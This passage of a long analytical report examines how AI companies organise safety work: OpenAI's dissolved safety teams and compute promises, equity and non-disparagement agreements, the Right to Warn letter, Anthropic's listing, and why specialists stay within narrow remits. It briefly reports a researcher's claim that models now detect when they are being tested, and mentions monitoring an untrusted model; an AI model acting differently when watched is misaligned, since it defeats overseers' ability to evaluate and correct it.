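Safety work is much more likely to get computing power when a launch depends on it, as with Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra. No OpenAI product had to wait for a result from the Superalignment team.

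OpenAI could have made its promise harder to break by reserving the chips for the team. An executive who wanted them for a product would then have had to take them away openly. Reserved chips may sit idle, though, and 25 people might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at once. Lending out unused chips and recording what the team was owed would have reduced the waste.

### The teams that followed

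Superalignment was the first of several teams that OpenAI broke up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. His estimate depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | Other research teams |
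| AGI Readiness | Advising on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 | Economists joined the chief economist, and the rest joined various teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | OpenAI dissolved it in early 2026 | Its seven staff joined other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | The Financial Times reported its closure in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leads for each type of risk |

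When Miles Brundage resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, he announced that the team was ending. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* explains that its economic researchers moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI did not directly replace the team's main function, which was to ask whether the company was ready for what it was building.

Critics often include Mission Alignment among the safety teams OpenAI has closed, which is only partly fair. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, who became "chief futurist" when it closed. A spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained the company's mission, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Yet Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands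 mission alignment team*, found that OpenAI had also described the team's work as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team had seven people and a largely educational job. It was never a substitute for Superalignment, and closing it removed much less safety research than closing Superalignment did. Gizmodo noted that Achiam resigned in July 2026, a few days before news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was also leaving.

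Heidecke left after OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain under her as interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about what counts as closing a team. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead work on particular risks. Dylan Scandinaro, the Preparedness team's former head, moved to the narrower topic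 of AI self-improvement. Jain may still see the whole range of risks, but she also runs other safety work.

Departures are weaker evidence than closures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. But so did the chief revenue officer, and commercial executives were leaving at about the same time.

### Whether safety needs a team of its own

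OpenAI's case for spreading safety work across the company is partly about speed. Chen told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can find faults earlier than a separate team that sees the model late, when there is little time to change it. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Different stages of development also call for different skills. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, monitoring them in internal use, and guarding against misuse after release.

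Superalignment's fate partly supports this case. As a separate team, it had to ask others for chips and was turned down, whereas safety researchers inside a major training project might share the project's budget. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra after the July reorganisation, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from accepting a delay.

But integration works best for problems that show up in the current model. Superalignment was set up to study systems that do not exist yet, and no product team works on those. An executive who runs both research and safety may also settle conflicts between them privately, leaving no refused request for anyone to object to. The speed Chen describes also creates a problem, since faster releases increase the need for safety work and leave less time for it.

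Figures on computing power would show whether safety work gained or lost from these changes. To be useful, they should include the share used each quarter for research on future systems, for testing before release, and for filters and monitors on products already in use. They should also separate new chips from old ones and compare how often managers refused requests from safety researchers and from other researchers. If integration works as OpenAI says, the shares for research and testing should have held steady or risen after each reorganisation. If only the share for product filters and monitors rose, the company would have been protecting its current products while neglecting the problem it described in 2023.

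Staff numbers would help less, because a company could count an engineer in an integrated team who spends a fifth of the week on safety as a full safety employee. Hours spent on safety would be a better measure. No frontier developer appears to publish either set of figures regularly, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and former employees' estimates.

The four years in OpenAI's promise end in July 2027. If its capacity has grown anything like the invented company's, a fifth of what it had secured in 2023 will by then be a small part of the total, so OpenAI could still keep the narrowest version of the promise without giving up much of its computing power. To show that it had, it would have to publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that it had since used for aligning superintelligence.

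## Shares, exit agreements and the personal cost of speaking out

Many of the people who described the shortage of chips on OpenAI's alignment team would not give their names, partly because they feared losing their shares. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares, so an employee who resigns in protest or criticises the company may lose a lot of money. It is harder to establish how often this risk changes what people do.

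### How pay in shares works

When a company grants shares to a new employee, she comes to own them by staying, on a schedule called vesting. Many schedules start with a cliff, a minimum period she must stay to get any shares. Business Insider explains that tech workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for shares, which often make up most of their pay.

An employee who owns shares may be unable to sell them. While a company is private, staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from eligible holders. After it lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for a set period.

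In this invented example, a company grants an employee 4,800 shares worth $100 each. They vest at 100 a month over four years, with a six-month cliff, so the first 600 vest together. In the last column of the table, the company can also cancel vested shares if she criticises it after leaving.

| She leaves after | Vested shares | Unvested shares she gives up | Extra loss if she criticises the company |
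|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $480,000 | $0 |
| 6 months | $60,000 | $420,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 years | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 4 years | $480,000 | $0 | $480,000 |

With ordinary vesting, leaving costs her less as time passes, and after four years she can leave and speak freely without losing any shares. If the company can cancel vested shares, leaving and then criticising it costs her $480,000 whenever she leaves. The threat lasts as long as she holds the shares, which may be many years if she cannot sell them.

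She could also speak out and stay, losing her unvested shares only if the company dismisses her. With a one-in-five chance of dismissal after two years, her expected loss is a fifth of $240,000, or $48,000.

The table overstates her loss in one respect, because a new employer would probably give her shares too. But the new grant may not make up for a rise in the old company's share price. Suppose the price has tripled by the end of her second year. Her 2,400 unvested shares would be worth $720,000, while a new four-year grant of $480,000 would give her only $240,000 over the next two years. Unvested shares therefore give staff the strongest reason to stay at companies that are growing quickly, as the leading AI developers have been.

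### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to a passage of the report quoted by the programmer Willison, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or broke it, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

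Confidentiality agreements are standard in the industry, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) pointed out. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. OpenAI had also tied the clause to pay that people had already earned, a threat that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called "egregious and unusual".

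Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time reported that he stood to lose shares worth about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to criticise it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

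Sam Altman apologised the day after the Vox report. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He called the provision one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him as chief executive, and added "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving OpenAI power over former employees' shares. One paper with Altman's signature dated from April 2023. He had therefore formally approved the power he said he had not known about, though this does not prove that he lied, since an executive can sign a long legal document without noticing every clause.

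Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that executives took questions from staff at a meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could therefore presumably keep his. According to NBC Los Angeles, the company also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress it had caused.

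The threat worked if former employees believed OpenAI might cancel their shares, whether or not it ever did. The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could take a respected researcher's silence after leaving as a sign that all was well. Soon after the release, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* observed that few people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had freed them, so silence was still hard to interpret.

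### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They also argued that, until governments supervise these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

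They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares or other vested pay.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
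- Companies should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A company has good reason to worry about the last principle, because employees may disagree about what counts as a risk or whether a channel has failed. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that people should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed, and should not reveal more than necessary.

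Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees among them signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at a frontier developer. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, although the company had just promised not to take away vested shares. They may have distrusted the promise, or had other reasons to stay anonymous, such as protecting future jobs and friendships in a small industry.

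### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Huamani (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he left with none. Two more months of work would have given him his first shares shortly before the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. His decision to leave before any shares vested is good evidence that he was not exaggerating the danger of Anthropic's products to make them sound powerful, as some people suspect AI companies do.

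He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and stricter limits on the whole industry would probably make his shares less valuable. A warning about Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI. The shares may also have given him some financial security, which would have made it easier to resign.

Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was narrower than much of the publicity suggested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would, because he thought a company that feels it must race will end up having to "cut corners" or leave out parts of its oversight. He also described a fear of OpenAI and China that sometimes seemed excessive and could help staff justify pressing on. He said models were becoming harder to monitor too, because they now detect when someone is testing them. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales,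 2026), which draws on an interview Coxon gave to WIRED, likewise presents him as believing the race was moving too fast for him to remain in it.

His resignation is therefore evidence that he expected pressure, not that Anthropic had dropped a safeguard for money. After four months at the company, he may not have seen most of its decisions, so he could have missed a compromise. But his statement that he had seen no compromises is more credible because it weakened his own case.

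Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, replied "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Employees with shares at stake could thus say in public that their employer's technology might be catastrophic. This was probably easier at Anthropic than it would be at most companies, because its chief executive says similar things. Criticising a particular launch or a named manager would be harder.

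### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, NPR reported. Its roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees presumably have far more than recent ones.

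Dina (2026) notes in *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite* that staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the limit for this group, which also includes former employees, consultants and some directors, at 315 million shares. Further batches, some belonging to other investors, become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and a much larger batch follows the company's annual results.

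The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. An employee with 10,000 shares who sold 1,000 at the opening price received $111,500, while her other 9,000 lost about $209,000 by the next day's close. Before the listing, staff learned what their shares were worth only from occasional sales and funding rounds. Now they can watch the price respond to news, including news of a delayed model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company.

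Investors were already watching for slower growth. Dina reported that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by 144 per cent in the second. A delay that would have gone almost unnoticed in a private company could now cost employees money just before they are allowed to sell their shares.

But the listing also makes it easier for staff to leave. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle, whereas Kokotajlo had most of his family's wealth in shares he could not freely sell. Amodei made a similar argument about the company, saying that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Whether a listing makes staff more or less outspoken may depend on how much stock they have sold and how much they still expect to receive.

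Before its IPO, Anthropic considered making rank-and-file staff sell their shares through trading plans arranged in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such a plan would stop an employee who had seen an alarming test result from selling before the public heard about it, but she would still benefit from a high share price on the planned dates.

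Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 staff. The struggle began before the listing, so the new wealth cannot be the only cause. A company that hired thousands of people in a few years would probably have the same problem even if it paid them only in cash. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the money to make the problem worse by raising "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

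### From money to motive

Valuable shares can give an employee a reason to support caution, because shareholders also lose from a catastrophe. Suppose an employee has $1 million in shares, and a three-month delay would lower the share price by 2 per cent, costing her $20,000. If the delay also cut the chance of a company-ruining disaster from 5 to 2 per cent, it would save her an expected $30,000, before she counts the danger to her own life.

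Her shares still discourage her from resigning over it, because she would lose the unvested $500,000. If her resignation raised the chance of a delay by one percentage point, the expected gain on the shares she kept would be about $50. Every employee could be in the same position, hoping for a delay but unwilling to give up unvested shares to make one more likely. Companies in the AI race face the same collective action problem. Shares also give her no reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on outsiders and leaves the company's value intact.

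Some people speak against their own financial interest. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company listed, and within a day he was telling former colleagues that AI companies were overvalued. In an interview for *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026), he called the shares a "huge proportion" of his wealth. His complaint was about money, not safety, and he was starting his own business, but he had nothing to gain from a lower OpenAI valuation. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not think much about their shares. If he is right, the money may matter less day to day than when someone is deciding whether to leave.

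Cases like these show that shares do not always keep people quiet, but not how often they do, because people who stay silent for the money rarely say so. Resignations also change who is left, as in the wave of safety departures from OpenAI that Kokotajlo described to Fortune in 2024. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will seem calmer than the original group, even if nobody has changed their mind. Those who left are probably more alarmed than the average employee was. A survey of either group would therefore misrepresent what people inside the company thought.

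Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* connects employees' support for Altman in November 2023, the best-known case of staff acting together, with the millions of dollars their shares might bring them. Nearly all employees had this financial interest, so it cannot explain why a few refused to sign the letter supporting him. Those who signed may also have had other reasons.

Several of these reasons for staying quiet would remain even if companies paid everyone in cash instead of shares. One is status, because a researcher who sounds hysterical may lose influence over colleagues and officials. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but admit their fear in private. Another is loyalty, because a person who calls a project reckless is also accusing the friends who work on it.

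The belief that one's presence helps may be the hardest to assess. A safety researcher may stay at a company she considers dangerous because she expects a less careful person to take her place. She could be right, and if everyone who worried about AI resigned, nobody inside would argue for a delay. But the argument gets stronger as the company becomes more reckless, so it can justify staying through almost anything. She can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave and showing it to someone outside the company.

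## Why specialists stay within their own remit

Shares, loyalty and the hope of doing good from inside can keep an employee quiet about a danger she has noticed. The way a company divides its work can also stop her from noticing a danger, or from thinking it is hers to deal with. A company can employ hundreds of people who worry about AI and still have nobody working on the whole problem, because it hires each of them for one part. An employee's remit is the set of questions the company pays and authorises her to handle. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is in somebody's remit, and so is guarding it against theft. But usually only top executives have the remit to decide how fast the company should release models, and they also have to answer for lost sales.

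Suppose an invented company releases six models a year. Before each release, its testers estimate a 2 per cent chance that they have missed a serious flaw, and managers accept that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such flaw in a year is

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%.

The company then doubles its pace to twelve releases, and the yearly risk rises to about 22 per cent. If the testers also have less time for each model and their chance of missing a flaw rises to 3 per cent, the yearly risk reaches 31 per cent. Each test report still describes one model with a small risk. The testers could work out the yearly figure in a minute, but nobody has asked them for it.

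### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. Many officials contribute to a policy, so when it goes wrong it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Each can point out that she did only a small part, or that her refusal would have changed nothing. Thompson still wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known, instead of simply blaming the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing.

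*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility can be spread so thinly across roles, teams and ranks that no single person has to answer for a harm. This description fits AI companies well, and the same thing happens between companies. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), firms in an AI supply chain keep few shared records, so each can plausibly blame another, which creates a "nobody's fault" environment.

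Thompson mainly asked who should answer for a harm after it has happened. A company also needs somebody to look for the harm beforehand, and better records do not ensure that. If every tester at the invented company signs her report, investigators will know whom to blame for a missed flaw, but adding up the risks will still have been nobody's job.

### How jobs become narrow

Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that each person needs to know how to use the other parts but not how they work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. One who built machine-translation demonstrations expected the next engineer to know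 about bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another, who did AI research for the military, wanted more discussion of statistical bias in weapons but was less concerned about whom the customer aimed them at.

Outside their jobs, the same people could see the harm. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his field was helping to kill people with drones. Their detachment at work therefore seems to have come more from their role than from indifference.

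Promotion reinforces the division of tasks. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff, whose job is to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had little authority and had to win support through persuasion. Their companies judged product teams on launches and a few measures such as revenue or monthly users, so a colleague who delayed a launch to investigate a harm could damage her own career. One intern was asked to show that slowing a product down would save the company more money than it cost, but he never saw strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept rearranging its teams, and each change broke up working relationships that responsible-AI staff depended on.

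*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. Eleven of them volunteered for this work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews.

Specialists who do look beyond their own task often lack the authority to act on what they find. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits between July and September 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Eight worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could stop a project, and all five were in health care or finance. The one board at a technology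 company could only advise. A single board is very little evidence about an industry, but the health and finance boards show that specialists can have power over a launch. Both sectors were used to regulation and formal risk management long before they adopted AI.

Specialists may also lack information. One user-experience researcher in Widder and Nafus's study knew a good deal about how customers might use the product because he talked to them. But engineers filled in the ethics assessment, and he said doing so was not his role. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus wrote that the supply chain "fractures the knowledge" people would need to think about ethics.

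Many employees also assume that another team has the matter covered. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company reviewed its launches and was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A participant in Rakova and colleagues' study recalled coworkers responding to a new concern by asking, "Whose job is this?"

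Even people who agree that somebody must speak may each wait for another to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n colleagues see the same danger. Each gains b if at least one of them reports it, and reporting costs the person who does it c, which is less than b. Each stays silent with probability q. Reporting is worth b − c, and staying silent is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)), because silence pays only if someone else reports. A person is indifferent between the two when

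q^(n−1) = c / b,

so the chance that nobody reports the danger is (c / b)^(n/(n−1)). If reporting costs half of what it gains, the results are:

| People who see the danger | Chance that each one reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% |

In this model, hiring more worried people makes silence more likely. But colleagues can agree on who will speak, and twenty people complaining together have more influence than one, so silence is less likely than the model predicts in teams that trust each other. The model is more realistic for people in separate departments who do not know that others share their concern. A company can also remove the dilemma by making reporting somebody's job.

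Specialists can risk a lot by stepping outside their remit. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to discover a fault close to a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Others said the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, and many cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they scored badly on measures of code and efficiency, which do not count prevented accidents.

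### How far the interviews apply to frontier developers

The four interview studies took place between 2019 and 2023 and mostly concerned harms from ordinary products, such as bias and invasion of privacy. Probably few of the interviewees were deciding whether a model might help someone build a weapon. The samples are also small and partly self-selected. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The studies are therefore poor evidence of how often jobs become narrow, though they are good evidence of how it happens.

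Conditions have changed since then. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published up to August 2025. They found that awareness had grown and that responsible AI had become more professional and routine, but training remained limited and support uneven. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, though they criticise industry plainly. Only two of the studies reported controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what employees say holds them back than about what would help.

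One recent experiment suggests that specialists' narrow attention can be broadened. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings at a single organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training, but data scientists mostly ignored them, and one team filled in its forms after the fact to satisfy clients. The researchers then showed 29 practitioners short stories about harms their own systems might cause. Those who read surprising, concrete stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted once participants returned to work, where a launch date might have undone it.

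Many people in Rakova and colleagues' interviews described responsible AI as something of a taboo subject at work, but staff at frontier developers seem to talk quite freely about the largest risks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all the participants from frontier companies reported regular internal discussions about AI that speeds up its own development. One said that leaders raised their worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. But these discussions don't necessarily give anyone the authority to act on the risks.

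In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition weakens ethical oversight even where the formal structures survive. Frimpong calls this "ethics suppression", to distinguish it from ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language mainly to improve its image. Frimpong's account of Google illustrates the problem of many hands well. The company spread oversight across engineering, policy, legal, product and research units, which made ethics more visible but diluted the authority to settle disputes.

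The study's method cannot support its claim about competition. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and chose companies partly because they had known controversies, which would have excluded a company whose ethics staff quietly won their arguments. The study also has no company under weak competitive pressure to compare with the four. Microsoft showed little visible conflict, yet Frimpong counts it as evidence that even mature structures are at risk, so it is hard to see what would have counted against the theory. A stronger test would use a company's internal records, which outsiders don't have, to compare how often its reviewers changed or delayed a launch before and after a rival's major release.

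### What company researchers publish

Outsiders can also see from published research which safety problems companies assign to their staff. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into research areas and asked whether each area would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

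| Research area | Papers | How the work affects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | It makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | It impresses technical recruits and may lead to better models |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | It opens up markets where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and intentions | 9 | It helps satisfy regulators |
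| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | It may limit what AI agents can usefully do |

Six other areas had eight papers in total. Delaney and colleagues expected three of these areas to stay neglected unless governments, universities or charities paid for the work: building small examples of misaligned models to study, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start.

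The pattern fits the view that companies favour safety work that is also profitable, but it does not prove it. Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis. Anthropic produced most of the large body of work on models' inner workings, and the researchers thought the company's history might explain that volume better than commercial incentives do. An area can also be popular because progress in it is easier.

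*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers addressed a group of high-stakes issues that arise when people use the products, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright.

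Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publicise problems that could bring lawsuits or put off customers. However, the figure for universities, which do not sell chatbots, was only 6 per cent. This is probably partly because outside researchers can rarely see companies' records of how people use their models. The 4 per cent is approximate, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords and may have missed relevant papers that use other words.

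Publication counts miss a lot of safety work. A company may keep a defence secret so that attackers cannot study it, or a result secret because it would help a rival, and some researchers never find time to write their work up. Delaney and colleagues think work on hostile inputs is especially likely to stay unpublished. They found no papers on controlling models that a developer does not trust, yet two years later OpenAI was monitoring Astra at considerable expense. Counts also give a weekend's experiment the same weight as a year's work by thirty people. Because Delaney and colleagues were mapping technical research, none of their areas covers how fast a company should release models, and a researcher could publish in all of them without addressing that question.

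### A tester who distrusts the schedule

Suppose a specialist named Lena tests models at the invented company, which now releases twelve a year. She calculates the yearly risk and concludes that the release schedule is more dangerous than any single model.

She could start by saying so in her next test report. The report is meant to help managers decide whether to release one model, and this model has passed. They can agree with her paragraph about the schedule and still approve the release.

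A tester who objects to her AI company's release schedule may have a manager who agrees with her, but his job is to deliver test results on time. He can ask for two more testers, which would reduce the chance of missing a flaw, but he cannot ask for fewer releases. Her objection to the schedule becomes a request for staff because staffing is something her department can influence.

Lena might then go to the product manager, who can move a launch date. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did best when they got involved early and presented a harm as a matter of product quality. One of them almost never used the word "ethics" with product teams. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) likewise found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons other than ethics, such as cost, poor data or a lack of interested customers. Lena may therefore persuade more people with an estimate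 of what an emergency withdrawal would cost than with a moral argument. But this works only if the flaws she fears would hurt the company and not mainly people outside it.

The next step is to use formal channels. At OpenAI, an employee in her position could request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, without highly sensitive details. She could also report a suspected breach of the company's safety framework or a problem with how the company implements it. A fast schedule may not break any rule, so she would have to argue that it undermines the tests the framework relies on. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework does not promise anonymity or protection from retaliation.

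Some US government agencies have channels better suited to her complaint, because staff can use them to disagree with a policy without showing that anyone broke a rule. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process as a model. A panel considers the employee's case, and she can appeal its decision. Most agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often deterred people from using such channels.

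If Lena reaches the chief executive, she has finally found someone whose remit includes the schedule. He may be right to overrule her, because he may know things she does not, such as how well the company can withdraw a faulty model or how close a more careless rival is. But he also has more to lose from a delay than anyone else at the company, and if he overrules her, she can't tell whether he did so because of what he knows or because of what he stands to lose.

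Lena could slow the work down without permission. An engineer in Widder and Nafus's study disliked a client's plan to track the movements of garment workers who were at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Lena could also take longer over each test, but her managers would see a slow tester and never learn that she had found a dangerous schedule. Otherwise, she could only resign or go public, which would bring the financial cost described in the previous section and end her access to the results that make her warning credible.

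Lena's warning can fail even if nobody silences her. The company could make someone responsible for reporting the total risk from all its models over a period. Anthropic's regular reports on overall risk come closer to this than a separate report on each release does.

### The case for narrow jobs

Narrow jobs also prevent accidents. Specialists train for years to find flaws in a model's defences against hackers, and one who spent half her week on company strategy would find fewer. With clear remits, everyone knows whom to call when something breaks. If the whole staff were responsible for everything, the volunteer's dilemma would apply to every task, and each person would be tempted to leave it to someone else.

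Specialisation also limits false alarms. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups recommended giving people at many levels the power to stop an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. If 100 employees each had such a veto, and each independently misjudged one safe launch in fifty, together they would block 87 per cent of safe launches. Managers would soon find a way round the vetoes, and the next justified warning would get less attention. A right to demand a written answer from whoever has authority over the matter would be much less disruptive, and would still have forced someone at Lena's company to consider the schedule.

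Thompson's remedy keeps jobs specialised but adds new ones to cover the gaps between them. According to *What's my role?* (2024), he proposed creating extra bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different organisations or units. OpenAI's chief executive currently holds both the power to accept a risk and responsibility for the product that creates it, and Thompson's approach would separate the two. A new body can end up dividing responsibility among even more people. It helps only if its remit covers what the other remits leave out and it can do more than advise.

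### Whether to do safety work inside an AI company

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to take safety jobs at the companies developing it. Those in favour point out that employees can test the newest models and fix faults before release, which outsiders can seldom do. A specialist who makes a model harder to misuse reduces a real danger even if she never influences strategy. She may also affect how her colleagues think, and she will be in place if the leadership changes or if something happens that the public ought to know about. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed changed products when teams consulted them early, although they sometimes gave up on indifferent teams.

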